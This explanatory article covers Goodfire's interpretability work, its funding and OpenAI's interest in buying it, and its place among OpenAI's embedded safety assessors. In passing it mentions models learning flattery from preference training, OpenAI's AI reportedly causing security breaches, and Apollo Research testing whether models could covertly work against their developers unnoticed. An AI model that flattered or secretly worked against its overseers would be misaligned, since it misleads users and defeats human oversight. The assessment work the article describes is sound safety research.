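Developers can also use interpretability to find out why training went wrong. In September 2026, Ai2, a non-profit AI institute that publishes its training data and code along with its models, described Goodfire's work on preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. People who compare two answers may prefer one for its accuracy without noticing that it is also more flattering, and the model can learn to flatter as well as to be accurate.

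According to Ai2, Goodfire predicted how training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted changes to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains in ability. This work needs access to the training data, so an open developer was a suitable partner.

The approach has an important advantage over labelling features because researchers can test its conclusions with experiments. If certain examples cause a behaviour, training without them should reduce it. Anthropic's researchers relied on similar evidence when they traced Claude's Russian replies to faulty training examples. An explanation that leads to a successful fix is useful to a developer even if some of the feature labels behind it are wrong.

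### Investors and a possible sale

Investors have valued Goodfire more highly than one would expect from its published results alone. The company announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025, which brought its total funding to $59 million. Anthropic was among the investors. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

OpenAI then considered buying Goodfire for more than four times as much. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds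 that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata, whose argument that neurons are already readable had divided the field.

Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, according to reporting by The Information cited in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Working inside OpenAI

The two companies instead agreed to place Goodfire's researchers inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Depending on the work, assessors can use unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible for them. Few outside researchers have had such access to a leading developer's models.

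Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own platform to study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". OpenAI says the findings are primarily for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish "learnings and findings" as the work goes on.

The other assessors have made more specific promises to the public. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, with findings for both the company and the public. METR will set its own priorities in looking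 for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Mowshowitz thinks the four agreements fall short of that.

### What can Goodfire publish?

OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' publications and ask for delays, but Apollo's terms still leave room for criticism. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo can say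 so.

Redactions matter more for interpretability than for most tests of behaviour. A claim that a particular feature or neuron causes a model to deceive is hard to judge without the activations, the training data or the model, and a developer has commercial reasons to keep all three secret. Readers might see Goodfire's conclusion but be unable to check whether the label is accurate or whether a simpler method would have found the same thing.

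Goodfire's commercial position adds to the problem because it sells tools to companies that train models. An embarrassing report could lose it customers, and a report that its own tools had found nothing useful could do more damage. One of its investors competes directly with OpenAI, though OpenAI's rules include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may help with that conflict. As a public benefit corporation, Goodfire can weigh its mission against its profits, but that status doesn't oblige it to publish anything.

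Goodfire's record of disclosing its results is mixed so far. It reported that a smaller fine-tuned model had matched or beaten its detector at Rakuten, which a company concerned only with sales might have left out. It has said less about whether customers could rely on the features to explain the detector's decisions. At OpenAI, the most informative results to publish would be any problems Goodfire predicted from a model's internals before behavioural tests found them, along with the number of wrong predictions. Goodfire could release such counts without revealing OpenAI's weights or training data.
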